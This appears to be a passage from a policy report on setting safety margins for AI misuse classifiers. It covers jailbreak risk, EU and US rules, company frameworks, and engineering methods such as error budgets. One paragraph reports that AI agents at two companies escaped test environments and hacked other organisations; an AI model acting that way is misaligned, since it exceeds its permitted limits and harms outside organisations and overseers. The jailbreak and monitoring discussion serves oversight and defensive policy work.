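The last two rows assume that an unguarded assistant gives a 0.2% chance of success after 150 hours and a 2% chance after 450. Every change in the table breaks the limit. Moving five attackers in a hundred from the least persistent group to the most persistent is enough to break it.

The errors also multiply. If the number of attempts and the damage could each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true uplift could be anywhere from $375,000 to $3.75 billion. To stay within the limit even if both estimates were ten times too low, the developer would need a best estimate of no more than $500,000, a hundredth of the limit. That margin is calculated, but it comes from the experts' uncertainty, and better red-teaming wouldn't reduce it.

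A published universal jailbreak is worse than any of these changes. If it removes all the extra time, the uplift rises to $532.5 million. Clymer and colleagues simulated such a failure with example inputs and found that the risk took three months to pass the limit, because attackers in the model need weeks or months to do harm. A developer who tracked the risk after launch could respond within one month and stay below the limit. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this wouldn't work for harms that need only a few requests or a few days.

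Under their definition, a novice could spend just under $30,000, about twice the $14,000 at which FAR.AI's estimate stops for the best results in its tests. The true cost of a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 may be far higher than $30,000, but those tests don't show that a novice couldn't afford it.

The baseline can matter more than any of the estimates. If a developer subtracts the harm that attackers could do with a rival's badly guarded model, the uplift from its own model may be close to zero whatever safeguards it uses. Every company could make the same calculation and drop its classifiers. Anthropic avoids this by measuring harm against a world in which attackers have only the kinds of tools that existed in 2023.

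### Should anyone put a number on it?

In its 2025 report, Anthropic declined to calculate the risk of AI-assisted attacks with weapons of mass destruction, writing that this risk "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". It instead set itself the qualitative standard of identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in the way.

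*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, uses historical cases, experts' judgements and forecasting methods to estimate the risk that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. If AI enabled another 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly probability might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report equates this increase with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. By the rule of three, it would take 300 years without such an epidemic to show that the yearly probability was below 1%, so no company can check the estimate against experience before it has to decide.

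People who favour explicit estimates accept that the estimates are rough. Clymer and colleagues describe theirs as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but think it is generally more helpful than no model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that a developer can make transparent launch decisions if it knows what red-team result corresponds to an acceptable risk. A company that launches has judged the risk acceptable with or without an explicit estimate, and writing down the inputs lets other people challenge them.

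For example, Anthropic writes in its report that it expects highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or 36 to 73 days a year. If each jailbreak lasted five days before Anthropic fixed it, that would mean at most about 7 to 15 jailbreaks a year. Outsiders could compare that number with public reports, which they could not do if Anthropic had only used the phrase "significant obstacles".

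The case for using numbers is stronger in cybersecurity, where attacks are common and many cause measurable losses. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* describes work by the non-profit SaferAI, which models nine kinds of cyberattack. For each, SaferAI multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the harm. Separating attackers from attempts shows whether AI is creating new attackers or leading existing ones to attack more often, and a company might choose different settings for each case.

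Ratios may also be more reliable than the totals. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports a pilot survey in which cybersecurity experts and forecasters estimated the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers write elite exploits. An expert who is wrong about the original chance could still be right that it would triple.

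Sceptics can reply that a number is easy to misuse. A developer that wants to launch can choose a slightly lower damage figure and a slightly less patient attacker, and the result will fall below the limit. Clymer and colleagues recommend cautious inputs to guard against error, but they also warn that too much caution amounts to "crying wolf". Several steps of their example, including the claim that the inputs are cautious, rest only on "expert assessment", and a developer under cost pressure would often be the one choosing the experts.

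The safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that AI safety cases concentrate on tests of the finished system, whereas an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case rubber-stamps a decision. They also point out that safety cases and security cases developed separately, which matters here because safety methods come mostly from industries where nobody is trying to make the system fail. A fuller record of design decisions would make it harder to hide a convenient assumption, but the developer still wouldn't know how many attackers there are.

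By July 2026 Anthropic had moved some way towards measurement with its draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, on which each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Staff can raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it. This rule would suit an uplift model too, because staff could use their judgement to add caution but couldn't remove it under commercial pressure.

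An uplift model gives a company better grounds for rejecting a launch than for approving one. If the expected harm is above the limit even with inputs that favour the company, better data probably won't bring it below the limit. But an error in any one input could mean the true harm is above the limit when the best estimate is only just below it.

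## What margins do laws and company frameworks require?

An outside rule that fixed the safety limit, the margin or the method of calculation could reduce a developer's freedom to choose convenient assumptions. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explicitly requires a safety margin but lets each company decide its size.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over a model. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's Code of Practice, which is voluntary. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers these risks, contains ten commitments, divided into measures.

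Under Measure 4.1, a company defines tiers for each risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and explains how it will decide whether the risk is acceptable. When it makes that decision it must include a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin has to allow for limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

- the sources of the risk, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment
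- the assessments, for example if testers failed to draw out everything the model can do, or if similar assessments have been wrong before
- the safeguards, for example if people get around them or switch them off.

Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify its decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must include details of the margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must already include the details of the margins.

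None of these measures gives a number, a formula or a confidence level. The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something better. Companies may also describe a risk in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", in which case a margin might mean treating every "moderate" risk as "critical". That is a precaution, but the AI Office can't tell from it how much protection it provides.

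### What an entry for a cut-off could contain

The Code's margin applies to the whole risk from a model, so a company has to work out for itself what that implies for each deployment setting. Suppose its safety limit is that no more than 2% of harmful requests get through, including those that use jailbreaks. An adequate entry for its classifier could make one allowance after another:

| Allowance | Area in Measure 4.1 | Highest miss rate left |
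|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks may let through 1% of harmful requests before the company fixes them | Safeguards | 1% |
| The kinds of request that the classifier misses most may become twice as common | Sources of risk | 0.5% |
| Reviewers notice only 80% of misses | Assessments | 0.4% |
| The test has 10,000 harmful examples, and the company wants 95% confidence | Assessments | 0.29% |

The company would therefore choose a cut-off at which its test finds at most 29 misses in 10,000. The AI Office could challenge each allowance separately. The first allowance is the weakest, because red-teaming provides little evidence about how many harmful requests will use a working jailbreak.

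The entry might also show that the company isn't ready to launch. The first invented service in this report had the same 2% limit, and even the strictest cut-off in its table, 50, missed 0.5%. A test with 100,000 examples and perfect reviewers would raise the permitted rate only to about 0.46%, still too low for that cut-off to pass. It would help more if the company could show that jailbreaks let through only 0.2% of harmful requests. The permitted rate in the original test would then rise to 0.57%, and a cut-off of 50 would pass. That cut-off would cost $5,000 a day in false positives, compared with $1,000 at the cut-off of 80 that the company chose when it kept no margin.

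Measure 7.2 also requires the company to state the conditions that would undermine this reasoning. Here, they could include a jailbreak staying open longer than the company assumed, one kind of request more than doubling in number, or a later test with more misses than the entry permits. The company must also describe how it decided to proceed, including any role outside evaluators played.

### When the company loosens the cut-off later

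Measure 7.6 requires a company to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification. Examples include a serious incident, a near miss, new tools for the model and a change in how people use it. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish the update and a full new risk assessment before releasing the change.

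The examples don't include changing a classifier's cut-off. A large change probably counts, because the glossary treats versions with different safeguards as versions of the same model. But the chapter covers models, not the systems around them, so a company could argue that this rule doesn't apply to a separate filter.

The Code also requires an update at least every six months for a company's most capable models, unless a model's capabilities, tendencies and "affordances" (roughly, what its tools and circumstances allow it to do) are unchanged. A company that had only loosened its filter might claim this exception. The AI Office would have some grounds to disagree, because an appendix lists vulnerability to the removal of guardrails under "affordances and other systemic risk sources".

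The word "materially" is a problem when a company loosens its cut-off in small steps. Suppose its reported miss rate is 0.3%, and each month's change raises the rate by a tenth of its current value, to 0.33% after the first month. No single change looks material, but after ten months the rate is 0.78%. The company can avoid this by comparing every change with the last report instead of the previous month, and by naming a miss rate at which its justification fails. Exceeding that rate would then require an update, though the Code doesn't oblige the company to name one.

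### Signatories and enforcement

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025), which also reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the EU AI Act, but Article 55, which contains the duties for the most advanced models, doesn't mention a safety margin.

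The AI Office has a right to see signatories' margins, but the public might not see them. Companies must publish a summary of a report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove commercially sensitive information, and the summary needs only "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards. A company can therefore comply without publishing a margin. In its posts about Fable 5, Anthropic mentions a margin but doesn't quantify it.

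Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission can demand information, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers, including answers about its safety margins.

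The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. According to Cornelißen, the requests went to more than 30 recipients, mostly companies that weren't yet in informal contact with the office.

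The Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, after AI agents at both companies had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises press reports that the Commission is now preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing their replies. The Act exempts research, so lawyers doubt whether it covers escapes during testing.

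These cases may not clarify what an appropriate margin is. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about models becoming harder to monitor. An investigation could still address margins if it examines whether a company's original risk assessment allowed for error.

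Uuk also describes an open letter from campaign groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament, who complain that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check evaluation results. For the classifier above, that would mean rerunning the test on harmful examples that the company hasn't seen.

The possible fines are large compared with the cost of a margin. In the invented service, the stricter cut-off costs an extra $4,000 a day, or about $1.5 million a year, while a company with annual sales of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million. But the fine deters a company only if the company expects the Commission to prove that its margin was inappropriate. That is difficult to prove when neither the Act nor the Code specifies how large the margin should have been.

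### Buffers in the companies' own frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that sets capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The margin in these documents is mostly a buffer below the threshold, so that the company acts before a model reaches it. This buffer protects against a model being more capable than expected, but it doesn't determine how strict a classifier should be once safeguards are in place.

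Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave the buffer a number. It used "effective compute", the computing power that goes into training a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase, with warning tests designed to trigger at least sixfold before a model became dangerous. A model that only just avoided a warning could therefore grow fourfold before its next test and still be below the danger point by a factor of

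6 / 4 = 1.5.

This happens to be the safety factor used in aviation. But a beam's strength is much easier to measure than the amount of compute at which a model becomes dangerous. A model can also improve through better tools or further training that adds little to its effective compute.

All three companies later relied less on such multiples:

| Company | Early rule | Later approach |
|---|---|---|
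| Anthropic | Sixfold buffer, with tests after every fourfold increase (2023) | Forecasts of how much a model will improve before the next round of tests (2024) |
| OpenAI | Tests after every twofold increase (2023) | Tests before major releases and when a system is substantially more capable (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Tests after every sixfold increase, with a buffer of unstated size (2024) | An "alert threshold" that the company can adjust if progress speeds up (2025) |

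The later approaches are more flexible and probably more realistic, since effective compute had become a poor guide to what a model could do. They are also harder for outsiders to check. Anyone with the training figures could tell whether Anthropic had tested after a fourfold increase in that measure, but not whether its forecast was cautious enough.

*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, is a framework that companies can adapt to the EU's Code. It proposes brief tests after each doubling of effective compute. One version also includes a measurable tier for cyberattacks, which a model reaches if it can solve problems that take a typical human expert eight hours with a 50% success rate. The summary, however, commits companies only to "appropriate" safety margins, the Code's own word. METR warns that the draft may not comply fully with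 the Code and doesn't represent its recommendations.

### If a rival releases without safeguards

The frameworks also contain exceptions for competition. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

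Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do regardless of its rivals from stronger measures it recommended for the whole industry. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

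A strict filter prevents little harm if attackers can already use an equally capable model without one, but these clauses let every company loosen its limits toward those of the least careful one. Suppose a rival's model lets through 20% of harmful requests. A company that now lets through 2% could move to 19% and still be more protective. OpenAI's condition about overall risk ought to prevent such a large change, but OpenAI itself would judge whether the condition was met.

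The EU's Code contains a narrower exception of this kind. A company doesn't have to meet the Code's requirements for protecting a model against theft if a more capable model is free to download. Measure 4.1 has no such exception for filters. A signatory that loosened its filter because of a rival would still have to justify the remaining risk to the AI Office.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. METR quotes a clause requiring the framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The framework must also explain how the developer defines its capability thresholds and judges whether its safeguards are adequate. The law doesn't require a safety margin or set a failure rate.

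California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. If a company published a promise to launch only with 29 or fewer misses in 10,000, the state could enforce that limit. A promise to keep "appropriate" margins would be much harder to enforce, so a company's lawyers have a reason to prefer it. The maximum fine is also less than the yearly cost of the stricter cut-off in the example.

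New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, likewise requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not prescribe a margin. Both laws could still help indirectly. If a standards body agreed on a method for calculating margins, companies in California would have to describe how they took it into account.

### Should regulators set a numerical limit?

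A margin can be measured only from a definite limit. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung (2024) consider limits on risk itself, such as a rule that an AI system must not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They regard such limits as more principled than capability thresholds because the limits concern the harm that people want to avoid. Their main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably.

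As a compromise, they recommend that companies set a numerical risk limit, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions. They also recommend that regulators explore setting the risk limits, because regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

Basing a capability threshold on a risk limit makes everyday decisions easier, but errors in the risk estimate carry over into the threshold. Suppose the limit is $50 million of expected harm a year. Experts estimate that a model scoring 60% on a test of dangerous knowledge would add $20 million a year and one scoring 80% would add $200 million, so the company sets its threshold at 65%. If the estimates are ten times too low, a model scoring 60% would add $200 million. A company that publishes only the 65% threshold leaves out the harm estimates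 behind it, which most need checking.

Companies have mostly not followed the first part of the recommendation. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and nearly all the frameworks lacked a quantitative limit on risk. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. A low score doesn't show that a company's safeguards are weak, because the study graded documents and not how well the filters work. But without a stated limit, outsiders can't calculate a company's margin even if they know its failure rate.

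There is a good case for leaving "appropriate" undefined for now. Filters for insults and for biological weapons need very different margins, and a number that suits this year's attacks may be wrong next year. Decades of flights and a set of supporting rules backed aviation's safety factor of 1.5, and a regulator choosing a number for AI today would have no comparable record. Because the Code ties "appropriate" to best practice and the state of the art, its requirements can become stricter as methods improve, without a new law.

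That last advantage depends on companies learning what others do. The glossary defines best practice as what developers of these models accept as working best, but the details of their margins are in confidential reports. The AI Office sees all the reports and could publish anonymous examples of good entries. This would help companies that want to do better and embarrass those whose entries give only a one-word description.

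The strongest argument for a number comes from cost pressure. If a regulator requires a margin m below the limit p_max, a company that minimises cost faces the constraint

p(t) ≤ p_max − m,

and will loosen its setting until the failure rate equals p_max − m. It won't keep any more margin than the rule demands, but it can't spend that part. If the company may choose m itself, a smaller value is cheaper, and the same pressure that moves the cut-off also reduces the margin.

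A regulator could get some of this benefit before it knows the right number by standardising how companies calculate theirs. It could require every company to report a 95% upper bound on its miss rate, with separate allowances for jailbreaks, changes in use and errors in the test. Companies could still choose convenient allowances, particularly for jailbreaks, but the AI Office could compare these allowances across companies and with what happened after launch. This would work best for common, measurable harms. For a biological attack, the allowances would still rest mostly on experts' judgement, and a required format could make them look more certain than they are.

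## How can a developer launch without knowing the margin it needs?

A developer that can't calculate its margin can launch with stricter settings than it expects to need, measure how much harm gets through, and loosen the settings only when the measurements support it. Civil engineers have worked this way for decades, because they have to start digging before they know exactly what is in the ground.

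### Peck's observational method

Ralph Peck set out the observational method in a 1969 lecture, *Advantages and Limitations of the Observational Method in Applied Soil Mechanics*. According to the Institution of Civil Engineers' *What is the observational method?*, he argued that site investigations took a lot of effort and still gave an incomplete picture of the ground.

Under Peck's method, the engineer works out the most probable conditions and the worst conceivable ones, and designs for the most probable. Before digging starts, the engineer chooses what to measure, calculates the readings to expect under both sets of conditions, and decides how to respond to every foreseeable significant departure. Suppose a retaining wall is expected to lean 10 millimetres in the most probable soil and 40 in the worst. The crew might plan to stop digging at 20 millimetres and install extra props, which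 are already on site. Peck considered this planning essential and thought that engineers who skipped it gave only "lip service" to the method.

*The Observational Method* (O'Brien, Liew and colleagues, 2026) lists four conditions for using the method safely. Engineers must be able to get the critical readings reliably and in time, and to carry out the planned response in time. The ground and structure must not be prone to sudden or progressive collapse, and everyone involved must support the method. At Limehouse Basin in London, a trial indicated that a temporary wall designed for the most probable conditions might fail within seven days, too soon for the engineers to respond.

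Unlike Peck, O'Brien and colleagues recommend starting with more cautious assumptions than the most probable conditions, then making savings step by step as readings come in. They cite the tunnelling engineer Alan Muir Wood, who observed that starting from the most probable conditions usually costs more in the end.

### A procedure for an AI service

An AI company can make the same decisions before launch:

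| Decision | Building site | AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | More props than the likeliest soil needs | A strict cut-off and low rate limits |
| First stage | A small site trial | A small share of users |
| What to measure | Movement of the wall | Misses, open jailbreaks and false positives |
| Trigger values | The movement at which the crew adds props | The number of misses at which the company stops loosening or tightens |
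| Who may loosen | The engineer, with an independent checker's agreement | A named person outside the product team |

Fable 5's biology filter started strict in this way, though Anthropic published no miss rate when it loosened the filter.

A small first stage limits the damage from a bad setting, but it provides little evidence about rare failures. The first invented service in this report receives 1,000 harmful requests a day and has a safety limit of 2%. If the company opens it to 1% of users for two weeks, the service will receive about 140 harmful requests. Even if it blocks them all, the rule of three shows only that the miss rate is below about 2.1%.

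The trigger values matter most, because without them staff have to decide which results are unacceptable after seeing them. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report quotes the company's own requirement to "prespecify empirical evidence" that a system is within the accepted risk range. The published version lists things to watch, such as publicly available jailbreaks and leaked passwords, but gives no trigger values for them.

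Many engineers use a traffic-light system, in which green means carry on, amber means look more closely and red means act. O'Brien and colleagues set the red trigger before the point of unacceptable damage, and base the gap on how long the response will take.

### An error budget for misses

Google's software engineers use a similar system, called an error budget, to decide when they can release new code. A service that promises to handle 99.9% of requests correctly can fail on 1,000 in every million. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a team that halts all releases except urgent and security fixes once it has used up its budget for the past four weeks. If one incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must investigate the cause.

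The AI company can budget for misses. In a 90-day quarter the invented service receives 90,000 harmful requests, so its 2% limit allows 1,800 misses. A budget of 1,800 would leave no margin, and the company needs room for a jailbreak that spreads before it can respond:

reserve = misses a day during an attack × (days to notice + days to fix).

Suppose the company plans for an attack that raises misses to 50 a day, and expects to take two days to notice it and ten to fix it. The reserve is 50 × 12 = 600 misses, which leaves a budget of 1,200.

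| Cut-off | Expected misses a quarter | Daily cost of false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 450 | $5,000 |
| 60 | 810 | $3,000 |
| 70 | 1,260 | $1,800 |
| 80 | 1,800 | $1,000 |

The company launches at 50. It may loosen by one row at the end of a quarter if it expects the next row to stay within budget. If it overspends, it tightens by one row and may not loosen again until it has completed a full quarter within budget.

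If the first quarter produces about 450 misses, as the test predicted, the company moves to 60. If it produces 700, the test underestimated misses, and the company should assume that it underestimated them by the same proportion at 60. It would then expect 1,260 misses at 60, so it stays at 50. If the company does move to 60, it stops there, because 70 would use up too much of the margin. Running at 60 costs $2,000 a day more than running at 80, the cheapest permitted setting, and leaves a margin of 990 misses a quarter.

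Suppose the planned-for attack begins after 40 days at a cut-off of 60. The company has had 360 misses by then, and the attack brings the total to 960 before the fix. Ordinary misses use up the rest of the budget on day 79. The company then freezes any further loosening and returns the cut-off to 50. The quarter ends with about 1,260 misses, which is over the budget but well under the limit.

Slower detection requires a larger reserve, which shrinks the budget even if no attack happens. If the company needed two weeks to notice the attack, the reserve would be 50 × 24 = 1,200 misses, leaving a budget of only 600, too small for the cut-off of 60. Noticing attacks within two days is therefore worth $2,000 a day to this company, which gives it a commercial reason to pay for better monitoring.

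If the budget resets each quarter, a manager with 300 misses left near the end could loosen the cut-off for a week and then start the next quarter with a new budget. Thurgood's policy avoids this problem by always counting misses over the preceding four weeks.

Counting every miss equally is also too crude if some do much more harm than others. Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks could supply weights. For example, the company could count a miss at one level as five misses at the level below. A miss at the highest level should trigger a response no matter how much of the budget remains.

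### Counting misses that nobody saw

The company doesn't see most of the harmful requests its classifier misses, because the classifier blocks only the ones it detects. To estimate how many it missed, the company can audit a random sample of the traffic it allowed.

YouTube estimates the share of views that go to videos that break its rules by having reviewers check a sample, and Google publishes the estimate in its *Transparency Report*. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review paid for by Google, explains the sampling. Software scores each video for risk, and YouTube samples more heavily from the riskier groups. It then weights each group by its share of all views, so the overall estimate isn't biased. Barnett illustrates the benefit with an invented poll of 200 people, in which sampling more heavily from a small, divided group cuts the margin of error from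 4.1 percentage points to 3.4. With about 4,000 sampled views a day, YouTube estimated that 0.18% of views in early 2021 went to videos that broke its rules, give or take 0.01 percentage points.

Misses in the invented service are about 200 times rarer. At a cut-off of 60, it allows about 87 million requests a quarter, of which about 810 are misses. A random sample of 10,000 allowed requests would usually contain no misses.

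Suppose a stronger classifier, run afterwards, picks the 100,000 most suspicious of the allowed requests. Reviewers read a random 10,000 of these and find 70 misses, so the group contains an estimated 700 misses, and at most about 850 with 95% confidence. They also read 100,000 of the remaining requests and find no misses. By the rule of three, the rest of the traffic could contain as many as about 2,600 misses, which is more than the entire safety limit.

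To lower that figure to 300, the company would have to check about 870,000 requests without finding a miss. The total would then be at most about 1,150, just inside the budget. Paying people $1 per request would cost $870,000, nearly five times what the company saves in a quarter by moving from 50 to 60. Using software at a cent per request would cost only $8,700, but the software might miss the same requests as the classifiers.

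A developer can partly check its monitoring software by testing it on known attacks. Anthropic planned to run its monitoring classifiers on the systems that bug-bounty participants attack, to measure how often the classifiers detect people who get past the defences. The company can then correct its estimate for the share of attacks they miss, but the estimate will still be too low if real attackers are harder to detect than bounty participants.

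The company also can't audit conversations it doesn't store, so the sample excludes customers with zero data retention, and a careful attacker would want to be one of those customers.

### Faster warnings

An audit is too slow to catch a new jailbreak within two days. YouTube, for instance, waits 14 days after each quarter ends before calculating its rate, so that reviewers can correct mistakes. A company needs faster sources of information for emergencies, even if they can't supply a miss rate.

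Anthropic's 2025 report describes several ways to find jailbreaks. The company's bug bounty starts at $1,500 and pays more for better and broader jailbreaks. Stronger classifiers search past traffic for signs of jailbreaks, and outside firms watch public forums and black markets. In June 2026, Anthropic announced a reporting programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 and said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

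If few jailbreaks turn up through these channels in a month, the safeguards may be strong, or people may have stopped looking or found a buyer who pays more. Anthropic therefore planned to track the number of active red-teamers and whether other buyers would pay more for jailbreaks than it did. The hypothetical developer described by Clymer and colleagues goes further and buys jailbreaks on the black market when the price falls to what a novice attacker might pay.

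According to Anthropic's report, adjusting the classifiers to fix a weakness often takes 1 to 10 days, but an attack that exposes a fundamental flaw may require new defences that take weeks to months to develop. In the invented service, 50 misses a day for 60 days would come to 3,000, far over the limit. The company therefore needs a temporary measure it can apply immediately, such as a much stricter cut-off, and must accept the resulting complaints until the proper fix is ready.

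The response to the bypass that Amazon reported took more than ten days. Anthropic announced the new classifier 18 days after the US government acted, partly because it first reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. Fable was offline throughout, so the delay didn't leave users exposed. Clymer and colleagues recommend practising responses before launch, which would show a company whether its planned response times are realistic.

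### Harms that give no warning

The observational method suits spam or insulting messages, where hundreds of misses a quarter provide plenty of evidence and each one does limited damage. Google's *Embracing Risk* makes a similar distinction for ordinary software. Engineers can keep a service running while they fix profile pictures that sometimes fail to load, but taking the service down entirely would be appropriate if it showed one user's private contacts to another.

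The method works very badly for the risk of a biological attack. If the safety limit is one attack in 100 years, a service ten times over the limit would still have about a 97.5% chance of going a quarter without an attack. A quarter without an attack is therefore no reason to loosen the margin, and the company would get its first clear evidence only after an attack had happened.

The company can instead measure something that comes earlier, such as how long jailbreaks stay open. For the worst public jailbreaks, the maximum Anthropic expects works out to 9 to 18 days a quarter. The company could treat that as a budget, which one or two jailbreaks would use up if each took ten days to fix. But limiting this time protects people only if an attacker needs the model for longer than a jailbreak lasts. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little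 help from a model.

The measurements also go out of date when a new model arrives. O'Brien and colleagues describe three multi-storey car parks near tunnelling work at Heathrow airport. Two had no significant damage. The third looked similar but cracked after moving only 5 to 10 millimetres, because its stiff columns were fixed into separate foundations. A new AI model can likewise resemble the last one but be easier to jailbreak, or do more harm once jailbroken.

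Anthropic's report requires its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its safety policy, to reconsider the safeguards before the company releases a significantly different model or offers a riskier form of access. Returning to the strictest setting each time would be safer but expensive. The invented company needs a full quarter of evidence to loosen its setting by one step, so if it released a new model every three months and reset each time, it would stay at its starting cut-off of 50.

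A developer that lets people download its model can't use the method, because it can't tighten the safeguards on copies that other people run.

### When cost drives the schedule

A company under cost pressure can use a loosening schedule to remove its safety margin one approved step at a time. Google's approach to reliability openly encourages something similar. *Embracing Risk* treats a service's reliability target as "both a minimum and a maximum", because exceeding it by much wastes money and slows new features. A team that has trouble launching features may loosen the target. This is reasonable for a game or a video site, where the company loses customers if it misjudges, but when failures hurt outsiders, the same rule deliberately removes the margin that protects them.

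Trigger values don't help if managers explain away the readings that exceed them. In April 2004 an excavation beside Singapore's Nicoll Highway collapsed and killed four workers. The Singapore Government's *Committee of Inquiry Concludes String of Critical Design Errors Caused Collapse* (2005) attributes the collapse to design errors that left the supports about 50% weaker than they should have been. But instrument readings had also repeatedly exceeded their review levels. The builder recalculated the design to fit the new readings, a technique called back analysis, and kept digging. All the experts agreed that work should have stopped after the second recalculation. The committee warned that back analysis can become "a curve fitting exercise for the purpose of justifying the continuation of work".

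An AI company could do the same by recounting its misses. Suppose it finds 1,300 in a quarter, and reviewers then decide that 300 were harmless. The company is back within its error budget and can loosen its safety margin again. Some of those corrections may be right. Thurgood's policy allows for both errors a team counted by mistake and errors it wrongly left out, but a team that wants to launch will look harder for errors it can remove from the count.

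The best protection is to settle the definition of a miss and the trigger values before launch, and to have reviewers label the audit sample without knowing how much of the budget remains. The person who may loosen a setting shouldn't be responsible for revenue. At Nicoll Highway, one person was both the project director and the official responsible for independent supervision, a practice the committee said authorities should strongly discourage. Thurgood's policy sends disputes over the budget to the chief technology officer, who may also want the launch to go ahead.

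Tightening the cut-off should be easier than loosening it. Anyone on duty could be allowed to tighten it immediately, while loosening it would need a full quarter's evidence and an independent reviewer's agreement. O'Brien and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which an independent checker joins the engineers at agreed stages and examines the readings before the engineers make a saving.

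Singapore now has a framework for deep excavations under which engineers prepare a cautious design and a more optimistic one, and an independent checker and the authorities review both before work starts. Contractors dislike paying for a second design they may never use. An AI company would have less reason to object, since it could submit all the cut-offs in its table for approval at once.
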